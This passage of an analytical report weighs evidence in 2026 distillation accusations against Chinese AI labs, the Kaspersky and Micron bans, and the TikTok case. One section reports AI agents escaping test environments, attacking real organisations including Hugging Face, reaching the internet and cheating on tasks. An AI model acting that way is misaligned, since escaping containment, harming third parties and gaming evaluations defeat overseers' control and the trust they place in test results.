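| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

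Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. It wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake", but it published only a description of the evidence, so nobody outside the company can inspect the logs or account records.

As described, the case against MiniMax is the strongest. Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The DeepSeek traffic was only about 1% of the total, and a company could produce that much by comparing its own model with Claude on a few benchmarks. But benchmarking doesn't explain the many requests that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already been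 given, since that reasoning is useful mainly as training material.

The total averages under 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer might produce. Anthropic's case therefore depends on coordination between accounts. Coordination is harder to establish when the accounts belong to resellers. Anthropic wrote that one reseller network had mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, but did not explain how it had separated the two.

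Some reporting made the charge sound worse than it was. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Chinese companies had allegedly "violated corporate law", but Anthropic had accused them of breaking its terms of service and its regional restrictions.

### The September advisory

On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly used and the skills it had allegedly taken from them.

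| What the agencies claimed | What they offered in support |
|---|---|
| Six companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models | Lists of models, and descriptions of how the companies disguised their requests |
| Distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies build models | An inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns |
| The Chinese government was "likely" aware | No direct evidence |
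| DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading | DeepSeek's own technical report, with no alternative estimate |

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* called the advisory "unusually specific", but specific claims aren't necessarily accurate, and some of these look careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the period had ended and long after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the agencies got the dates wrong. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one Google model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI, although the agencies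 accused the companies of extracting "restricted proprietary" capabilities.

These slips show that nobody checked the lists very carefully. Outsiders can check almost nothing else in the document, so the slips are a reason to give the rest somewhat less weight, though they don't show that the central charge is false.

The claim about the Chinese government matters most to a regulator worried about state control, and it has the least support. American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. If these agencies followed that convention, they allowed at least a 20% chance that Beijing did not know. They also did not say when Beijing knew. Anthropic's accusation was world news in February, so Chinese officials certainly knew of the allegations by then. Evidence that they knew of the practice in 2024 would mean more, but it still would not show that they ordered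 it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies had inferred government awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* went beyond the agencies' wording, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), from a Chinese publication, kept the original "likely".

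According to CNAS (2026), the White House science office had already said in an April memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Three agencies of the same government were unlikely to contradict this five months later, so their overall verdict adds little to the memorandum. The advisory also came out shortly before planned talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, which gives a reason to suspect a political motive. Neither the government's earlier position nor the timing is evidence about whether the requests happened.

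### What the accused replied

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because guilty companies might well keep quiet, but so might innocent ones that want to stay out of a dispute between governments.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that she had not addressed any of the charges against particular companies. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, threatened countermeasures, and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. It had taken the same position in July, when it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American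 models and defended distillation as widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The denial and the defence don't contradict each other, but a government sure of its denial would have less need to defend the practice.

The one specific rebuttal concerned K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He did not publish the information. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. It also reported that other experts called the accusation "political"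 and "reckless".

Xian's arithmetic is less persuasive than it looks, because Fable 5 first launched in June and 1 July was the day it came back after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch it off. Developers also keep adjusting a model after its main training, and K3's developer could have used Fable's answers at that stage. The short interval still makes it very unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable.

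Independent researchers mostly accept that Chinese companies distil American models and disagree about how much it helps. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer had visited the accused laboratories, attributes the practice among independent companies to their lack of the user data that big technology groups have. Nathan Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use a model as expensive as Fable as a teacher in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and that doing so would not help them much. According to a reader's comment on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, his view of the February accusation was that distillation had a real but mixed effect for the Chinese companies in general and a negligible one for DeepSeek.

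If he is right, the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI fails even if every request they describe took place. Only the developers could measure how much a model gained, because that would require training one version with the American outputs and another without them.

### Evidence that only a competitor holds

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It said the apparent speed of Chinese progress had misled people into thinking the controls were failing, when much of that progress depended on American models. That may be true, but the claim also serves Anthropic's interests.

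Corroboration helps if it comes from separate records. Wildeford and Bearman wrote in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published evidence of such campaigns. Each company sees only its own traffic, so three similar accounts are stronger evidence than one, although all three companies would benefit from the same policies. Just Security adds that OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. The advisory is less independent than it appears. Its account of MiniMax moving its traffic within 24 hours matches Anthropic's, and Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the two accounts probably come from the same logs and should count as one piece of evidence.

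A false accusation would also have hurt Anthropic, because it claimed to have traced traffic to identifiable people. I think Anthropic is unlikely to have invented such detailed claims, and a mistake about who was behind a reseller's accounts seems more plausible. Taken together, the evidence makes it very probable that at least some of the named companies distilled American models on a large scale. How much they benefited and what part Beijing played are largely unknown.

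A neutral auditor could check the accusation if Anthropic let it examine the logs and payment records in confidence. The auditor would also run the detection method on traffic from companies that nobody suspects and report how often it wrongly flagged them. This error rate matters because, as SecureWorld observed, benchmarking and heavy business use can look like distillation. UK AISI would have the technical skill for this. But Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI its latest model for testing before release.

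Another check would use the accused model itself. The agencies recommend quietly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Anthropic could send them ten harmless oddities, such as an unusual but correct way of solving a problem, after depositing a sealed list with the auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on those answers would reproduce each oddity 30% of the time and an unrelated model 5% of the time. If the Chinese company's downloadable model reproduced four of the ten, the likelihood ratio would be

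(0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶) / (0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 207

If the model reproduced none of the oddities, the ratio would be (0.7 / 0.95)¹⁰, or about 1 to 21 against the accusation. The test could therefore provide evidence for or against the accusation, and anyone with a copy of the weights could repeat it. It assumes that the oddities are independent and that no reseller's other customers had posted them online. The Next Web objected that degrading answers on suspicion alone would give innocent customers worse service. Using oddities that are still correct answers would avoid most of that harm.

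### What distillation would prove about danger

If the accusations are true, the companies broke Anthropic's terms, deceived it about who they were, and may have cost it money. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (May 2026) warns that the phrase "distillation attacks" could lead people to associate an ordinary research technique with crime. The White House made a similar distinction in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development and that only the covert, large-scale kind is unacceptable.

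That distinction weakens China's charge of a double standard. The Commerce Ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but a company that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need false accounts. The right comparison is with American customers who broke the same rule. The comment on Interconnects is right that the clause against using Claude to build competing models applies to everyone, so an assessor could ask Anthropic how many American customers it has caught and what it did about them. CyberScoop raises a different comparison, with the artists, authors and media organisations who are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. An official who calls distillation theft should be able to explain how it differs from that training.

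Anthropic's safety argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because training on Claude's helpful answers leaves out the requests that Claude refuses. But a developer can add refusals afterwards, and a regulator can test for them. The agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 around then and found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Once testers have measured a model's safeguards, the source of its training data adds almost no information about them.

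One item in Anthropic's account does concern users. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts asking Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. This would support CrowdStrike's preferred explanation for DeepSeek's trigger words, that they are a side effect of censorship training.

The accusations bear more on competition between states than on product safety. If distillation helps China develop powerful AI sooner, American officials have reason to care, whatever they think of the models' safety. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a further worry, that the Chinese military could use distillation to make small models. The paper is evidence about the military's interests, but it doesn't show that any of the six companies helped.

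### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity test. Models from Anthropic and Meta also left their test environments that summer and attacked real organisations. K3 did not attack anyone, but in August Frontier Security, an American company, reported that the model had reached the open internet from a test environment made by UK AISI and used that access to cheat on its task.

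The causes were similar. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that a faulty set-up let K3 out, and that the three American companies blamed an error by Irregular, the security firm that tested their models. UK AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). According to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, Frontier's researchers warned that other models with the same access could probably do the same. K3's escape from a faulty environment was therefore about as likely whether Moonshot was careful or careless, and should hardly change anyone's view of the company.

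They still thought K3 was the worse case because anyone can download it, whereas the American models were unreleased or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, said that the lack of safeguards "makes this a very good hacking model" (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). He is right that Moonshot cannot recall the weights. But that was true before the escape, and K3 scored well below the leading American models in government hacking tests. Cheating on a test also shows little about whether a model refuses a criminal's request, which is what safeguards are for.

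The comparison of developers' conduct favours Moonshot, because K3 escaped during someone else's test. OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for the tests of their own models, even where a contractor made the mistake, and other organisations suffered as a result.

Headlines tended to identify K3 as Chinese, including those in The Straits Times, The Standard and Engadget. So did OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents. Axios, by contrast, presented the break-in by American models as a skill of AI in general. A few headlines prove little about the press as a whole, and the articles themselves were fairer. The Straits Times made clear that K3, unlike the American models, had not tried to breach anyone's website, and OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment*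 treated the K3 incident as the latest in a series of failures at American companies and UK AISI itself.

Officials also drew different lessons from the American and Chinese escapes. The American escapes led government leaders to call for stricter screening and more secure test environments, according to The Straits Times, while Khanna cited K3's escape as a security concern about a Chinese model. The head of Hugging Face, which was attacked, praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the safeguards on American models got in the way, so a Chinese model's looser restrictions helped it defend itself against American agents.

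### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the attacks compromised the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, and described them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. According to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

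CrowdStrike investigated and concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker after money. Lee (2026), *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that looks for ways into computer systems with little human help. The attacker combined it with three AI models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code. Grok is American, as is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike named the American products as well as the Chinese ones, which is some evidence that it was even-handed.

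This is evidence of misuse by a third party. The thief's use of Chinese doesn't show that the Chinese state was involved, and neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai has any reported connection with the attacker. The case shows that these models can be useful in real crimes. Nathan Lambert had remarked on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and CrowdStrike did so the next day. That weakens whatever mild reassurance the earlier lack of reports gave, though it isn't clear how much each model contributed. The attacker could switch between three models and might have managed without any one of them.

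Popular products also turn up in crimes because many people use them. Chen and Li report that Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for 19 weeks in a row. A Chinese model would therefore appear in many attacks even if it were no more helpful to criminals than its competitors. To show that it was more helpful, an investigator would have to compare its share of attacks with its share of use, which is impossible from one case.

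What DeepSeek and Z.ai could have done depends on where their models were running. If the attacker had downloaded the models, the companies can be criticized only for releasing the weights. If the attacker used the companies' own services, the companies had records and a chance to notice. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, would have had the same chance if Grok ran on its service. South Korean investigators can ask all three companies whether the requests passed through their systems and, if so, when they noticed and whether they closed the account.

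## Ownership, law and state ties: Kaspersky and Micron

Investigators in South Korea could study what a hacker had done, but a regulator often has no act to study and knows only where a developer has its headquarters, who owns it and what its government could order it to do. Such evidence about a developer's position can justify a precaution, and the United States, Germany and China have all relied on it, but it applies equally to every company in the same position.

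### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep the secrets of that work. People disagree about how much Beijing can demand of a company under this law.

Those who read the law broadly point out that it defines little. According to an article in Lawfare, an American website on national security law, it covers secret and open intelligence work, at home or abroad, to protect almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. The authorities can detain people who "obstruct" that work, but the law doesn't explain whether declining to help counts as obstruction. The American National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warns that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese employees of US companies to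 help with intelligence work, so American ownership doesn't put a company's Chinese office out of reach. The center cautions against relying on its bulletin for legal analysis.

Chinese officials emphasise the words "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. They read Article 7 as a general civic duty that gives nobody the power to make a company sabotage its foreign customers.

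The narrow reading of the law is reassuring only if a court would rule against the security services when a company received an unlawful order. If the state can get its way without clear legal authority, the wording matters little. For the same reason, the law's passage should not have caused much alarm. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* concludes that the law codifies existing practice, although it also adds significant new principles. An assessor who already thought in 2016 that Beijing could pressure Chinese companies had only slightly more reason to think so in 2017.

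American companies can be legally compelled too. A 2018 US law requires American providers to hand over data under a valid order even if they store it abroad, and the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. American companies can fight such orders in independent courts, which is a real difference, but an assessor has to explain why it matters and can't simply quote Article 7.

### The American order of 2017

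Kaspersky is a Moscow company that sells antivirus software around the world. On 13 September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ordered federal agencies to find and remove its products. According to MeriTalk, the department gave three grounds: antivirus software has broad access to files and high privileges on the computers it protects, some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law placed requirements on the company. Only the second ground was specific to Kaspersky, since the first is true of every antivirus product and the third of every Russian company.

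The department did not need proof of misuse, since such directives can address a "known or reasonably suspected" threat (Department of Homeland Security, 2017). CISA's *BOD 17-01* gives agencies 30 days to look for the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin, but presents no evidence. It exempts Kaspersky's training courses and threat reports, which fits a concern about access because they need little access to federal computers. It also exempts Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which fits that concern less well.

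The University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Global Weekly Executive Summary, 22 SEPT 2017* (2017) reported that nobody had publicly presented evidence of compromised data or collusion. In October 2017, American newspapers cited unnamed officials who said that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret US files on a home computer, and that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky's network had watched such searches. Kaspersky replied that its software had collected files from a computer because it had recognised American hacking tools as malware, and that the company had deleted the files.

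This is the strongest public evidence of misuse. A legitimate antivirus program might well have collected the files, since part of its job is to send suspicious code to its maker for analysis. Only the reported Israeli sighting clearly supports the accusation, and outsiders can't check it.

Congress then wrote the ban into law, and Kaspersky sued, arguing that the law was a bill of attainder. The US Constitution forbids such bills, which punish a named party without trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). According to D.C. Circuit Breaker, a blog about the court, Judge Tatel found the ban a reasonable response to the danger of Russian cyber-operations. The judges had to decide whether Congress was preventing a risk or punishing Kaspersky, so the ruling doesn't establish that Kaspersky spied for anyone.

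### Germany's warning of March 2022

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) argues that antivirus software needs a permanent encrypted connection to its maker's servers, at least for updates, and that customers have to trust the maker because they cannot check what passes through it. Russia had threatened Germany, the EU and NATO, and a Russian maker might attack its customers willingly or under orders, or hackers might use it without its knowledge.

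The warning did not allege that any of this had happened. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI had advised against the software even without proof of a concrete threat. Kaspersky (2022) responded that the BSI's decision was based on "political grounds" instead of a technical assessment.

In 2017 Kaspersky began a transparency programme to earn trust, including centres in Switzerland and elsewhere where outsiders could examine its code. As with Britain's inspection of Huawei, this helps only if the inspected code matches the code customers run. An antivirus maker updates its code all the time, so a clean inspection does not protect customers against a later malicious update.

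Secorvo (2022), a German security consultancy, agreed that the update channel was ideal for an attack but objected that no intelligence service planning to use it would wait for weeks. The BSI had already warned in February of Russian cyberattacks. But an attack through Kaspersky would probably work only once, so Russia might have saved it for a worse crisis.

The German courts let the warning stand. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*, the Higher Administrative Court in Münster reasoned that antivirus programs have security gaps in the legal sense because of how they work, and that Russia's conduct made the gap in Kaspersky's software dangerous. The first part of this reasoning applies to every antivirus maker, and the second to every Russian one. The court also held that the warning "was not politically motivated", according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*.

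Kaspersky then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) dismissed the complaint as inadmissible, noting that the lower courts had made only a summary review and had not decided the main case. Kaspersky later described this as a finding that the warning's legality was unclear, which goes a little further than the judges did. By February 2026 there was no sign that the company had brought the main case, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*.

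### What the agency's file shows

Journalists from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Spiegel obtained nearly 370 pages of the BSI's records through a freedom of information request. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* summarises their report. The BSI began discussing Kaspersky barely a week after the invasion. When Kaspersky asked for the agency's backing, the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, told staff not to respond. The interior ministry, which supervises the BSI, became closely involved.

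On 14 March the BSI sent Kaspersky notice of the warning and gave it three hours to reply. The message went to two shared mailboxes, and nobody answered in time, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law who read the file for the journalists, concluded that the BSI "clearly worked from the result", although the law requires it to act on scientific and technical knowledge.

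The deadline is the best evidence for his view, because an agency that expected the reply to affect its decision would have allowed more time. Kaspersky's complaint that the BSI ignored its offers of tests and audits is weaker evidence, because the BSI's argument did not depend on any flaw in the code, so no test could have answered it. The ministry's role is ambiguous too, because whether Russia would attack Germany through a software company is partly a foreign policy question, and the BSI's engineers had no special knowledge of foreign policy.

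The public record is also incomplete. BSI's *Ihre Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2022), a reply to one request for the file, says the agency had withheld classified material, including information about intelligence matters. It had also withheld an unnamed company's business secrets because the company refused consent. Readers therefore can't tell whether secret intelligence supported the warning. The court had ruled before the file became public, but Kaspersky says it had studied the agency's files for those proceedings, so the judges may have known much of what the journalists found.

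The file shows that the BSI decided hurriedly and with political involvement, and probably no reply from Kaspersky would have changed the decision. It contains little evidence that officials wanted to help German antivirus companies, and fear of blame is a likelier motive. BornCity's writer imagined the outcry if the BSI had said nothing and an attack had followed. Fear of such an outcry would push an agency towards a warning regardless of how likely an attack was.

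Comparing Kaspersky with Protelion, another Russian-linked company, helps show whether Germany applied the same standard to both. Protelion, formerly called Infotecs, sold encryption software in Germany, and its Russian parent had worried American officials since 2018. The Bundesregierung (2022), Germany's federal government, told parliament why it had warned the public about Kaspersky but not about Protelion. It said it had no sign that Protelion's product was widely used or important to German security, so a detailed investigation would have been disproportionate. The domestic intelligence service had quietly alerted the companies it knew to be possible users. The policy is consistent if the government treated the two companies differently because of how much damage an attack could do. But it gave this explanation only after a television programme had made Protelion a scandal, so it may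 have found the reason afterwards.

### Four years without a known attack

On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department went further than Germany and banned Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans or updating copies already in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* applies an "undue or unacceptable" risk test to Kaspersky's business, which does not require past misuse. As quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky Software in US* (2024), the department relied on "the ability to gather" business secrets and personal data for the Russian government. People could legally keep using the software at their own risk. Cutting off updates closes the channel Washington feared, but leaves those people with an antivirus program that cannot recognise new threats.

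Germany's warning about Kaspersky is still in force. In January 2026, Michels, the company's head of European public affairs, argued in letters to the BSI and members of parliament (*Kaspersky-Warnung*) that the warning had become unlawful. A new rule requires the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. Michels quotes minutes of a December 2025 BSI management meeting, where a department head argued that withdrawing the warning would "raise doubts for no reason" and that the facts had not changed. Michels adds that the responsible department had recommended removing the warning.

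These quotations come from one party, but Michels sent them to the BSI's president, who would have recognised a false one. The worry about raising doubts is about the agency's reputation, not whether Kaspersky is dangerous. The other reason is relevant but not quite right, because four years of war without a publicly known attack is a new fact.

The absence of a known attack should count for more the likelier it was that an attack would have happened and come to light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the BSI began with a 20% probability that Russia was willing to attack through Kaspersky's updates. If a willing Russia had a 50% chance of trying and being caught by 2026, that probability falls to 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. If the chance was only 10%, because Russia was saving the attack or because the warning had driven the best targets away, it falls to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%. The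 BSI could reasonably keep the warning in either case, but it should be able to say which is closer to its view. Its spokesperson told heise online only that the reasons had not changed.

### China's cases against Micron and Nvidia

American companies have faced the same argument. On 31 March 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Japan announced limits on its exports of chipmaking equipment the same day. The United States had restricted chip exports to China the previous autumn, and in December it had put YMTC, a Chinese competitor of Micron, on a trade blacklist. On 21 May, as the G7 leaders ended a summit at which they had promised to resist economic coercion, the regulator announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems. It did not describe them, but it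 told operators of critical infrastructure in China to stop buying the products.

The timing suggests retaliation, and Chinese memory makers stood to gain, but neither fact shows that the chips were safe. A regulator could have issued the same statement whether it had found a flaw or only wanted to retaliate. Keeping a flaw secret until the company repairs it can be sensible, but it also stops others from confirming that the flaw exists. The BSI's warning about Kaspersky was better evidence because it named a mechanism that engineers could examine. The argument from position is also weaker for Micron than for Kaspersky. A memory chip has no connection of its own to its maker, so Washington would normally have had to tamper with it before it left the factory.

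On 31 July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to satisfy American export rules. The American government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again. This time the regulator gave a reason, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claiming that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. A bill introduced in Congress that May would indeed have required location checks in advanced chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, recommended exploring them. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

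The proposals are good evidence that some American politicians want to control chips after export. They are slight evidence against a tracking function in the H20, because lawmakers seldom campaign to require a feature that already exists, though they might not know about a secret one. A Chinese company deciding what to buy in 2027 would have more reason to worry about the proposals than one that already owned an H20.

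### What position can and cannot distinguish

The evidence against Kaspersky looks different when sorted by how many other companies it fits.

| Evidence | Companies it fits |
|---|---|
| Wide permissions and an encrypted update channel | Every antivirus maker, including American ones |
| Russian law and wartime threats | Every Russian company |
| Officials' alleged ties to Russian intelligence | Kaspersky and any company with similar ties |
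| The 2017 reports about secret files | Kaspersky |
| Code inspections and audits | Kaspersky, in its favour, and any company that allows them |

The German warning relied on the evidence in the first two rows. That evidence can raise an assessor's prior for a whole group of companies, but its likelihood ratio within the group is 1, so it cannot show that Kaspersky is more dangerous than another Russian antivirus maker. Kipker concluded that the BSI should have warned about Russian products in general.

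A rough calculation shows why war and the update channel matter so much. The probability of an attack through a product is the probability that the state wants one, times the probability that it can use the company, times the probability that the product offers a way in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these are 1%, 80% and 90% in peacetime, which gives about 0.7%. If war raises the first figure to 10%, the result is 7.2%, ten times as high, although nobody at Kaspersky has done anything. The increase is the same for every Russian company with a similar product.

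Kaspersky's own conduct affects mainly the second figure. If its audits and controls cut that from 80% to 60%, the result would fall to 5.4%, a useful reduction but not enough to cancel the effect of the war. Michels lists many such measures, including an audit of how the company develops and releases its virus updates. They are more relevant to outside hackers and disloyal employees than to an order that the management obeys.

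If the chance of getting in through a product were, say, 5% instead of 90%, the wartime risk would be 0.4%. Whether even 7.2% justifies replacing a product depends on the user. The BSI says most well-known antivirus programs work reliably, so switching is fairly easy, and an electricity company could have good reason to do it. A household has much less to lose from a Russian attack. The BSI ranked private users as probably the least exposed, but advised them to switch too.

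### A downloaded model and a hosted service

An AI model can reach its user in two ways, and the argument against Kaspersky fits one of them much better than the other.

| Question | Service on the developer's servers | Model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer read what users type? | Yes | No, if the machines are offline |
| Can it change the model overnight? | Yes | No |
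| Can its government cut users off? | Yes | Only from later versions |
| Could it have planted a hidden function earlier? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the outbreak of war raise the risk? | Yes, at once | Very little for copies already downloaded |

Someone who uses DeepSeek's app is in much the same position as a Kaspersky customer in March 2022, except that antivirus software has deeper access to a computer. The app relies on an ongoing connection to servers the user can't inspect, and a new order from Beijing could take effect the same day. A company that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights has a fixed file, which it can test for as long as it likes and confirm hasn't changed. Its main remaining worry is a backdoor planted before the download.

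If the company runs the downloaded model inside an agent program that updates itself, the maker of that program has the kind of access Kaspersky had, and its country becomes relevant. The company also needs to decide again on each new version of the model, and a version released after a war began would deserve more suspicion than one released before. Renting the model from an American cloud company removes Beijing's control over the servers but gives Washington some control. An American bank may not mind that, but a Chinese bank would and a German bank might.

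A ban on "Chinese models" that ignores these differences is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer's position is a strong reason for concern only with hosted services. The same distinction also raises concern about American developers, since most of the strongest American models are available only as a service. A regulator in Berlin or Beijing who applied the BSI's reasoning to them would find the same permanent connection, and Washington has publicly used its power over a developer by ordering Fable 5 shut off.

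## Court review of the stated reason: TikTok and Anthropic

Outsiders learned how Germany's BSI had decided to warn against Kaspersky only because journalists requested its file. A judge can order an agency to produce such a file, make officials explain it in sworn statements, and hold government lawyers to their concessions. Researchers who study bias lack these powers and infer motive from how people respond to evidence, but an unbiased person with different priors could respond the same way. A judge can instead examine what officials wrote before they needed a justification, whether they acted as though they believed the reason they gave, and whether that reason changed when challenged.

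In 2019 the US Supreme Court used this kind of evidence in a case about the census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he was adding a citizenship question because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court called his explanation contrived and sent the decision back, although it also held that adding the question could have been lawful if the stated reason had been honest.

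### Why Congress told ByteDance to sell TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had sold it. Both parties supported it, and the House had passed an earlier version 352 to 65.

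The government argued that China could make ByteDance hand over Americans' personal data, which would help it recruit or blackmail them, and that it could secretly tell the company what to show them. Most of the evidence concerned ByteDance's position, as it had with Kaspersky. Government lawyers conceded before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that they had no specific intelligence of China manipulating TikTok's content in the United States. But they had evidence that ByteDance had altered content elsewhere at China's request, and that China had spent years collecting data on Americans. The judges remarked that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content on China's orders.

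TikTok had offered safeguards called Project Texas, on which it said it had spent more than $2 billion. Under the plan, an American subsidiary would control American users' data and keep it on servers run by Oracle, an American company. Oracle would also inspect the app's source code, and the government could shut the app down if ByteDance broke the rules. Officials negotiated over the plan in 2021 and 2022 but rejected it, saying that some data would still reach China, that they could not monitor compliance, and that they did not trust ByteDance. Oracle had estimated that reviewing the code, about two billion lines, would take three years. Anyone can weigh the objection about monitoring, and Britain's experience with Huawei supports it. The lack of trust is harder to assess, because no safeguard that relied on ByteDance's cooperation could have overcome it.

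### The Supreme Court's ruling on TikTok

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the deadline. The Court relied only on the danger to personal data. This made the law easier to defend, because American judges are much more suspicious of laws that target speech for its content than of laws that burden speech while pursuing another goal.

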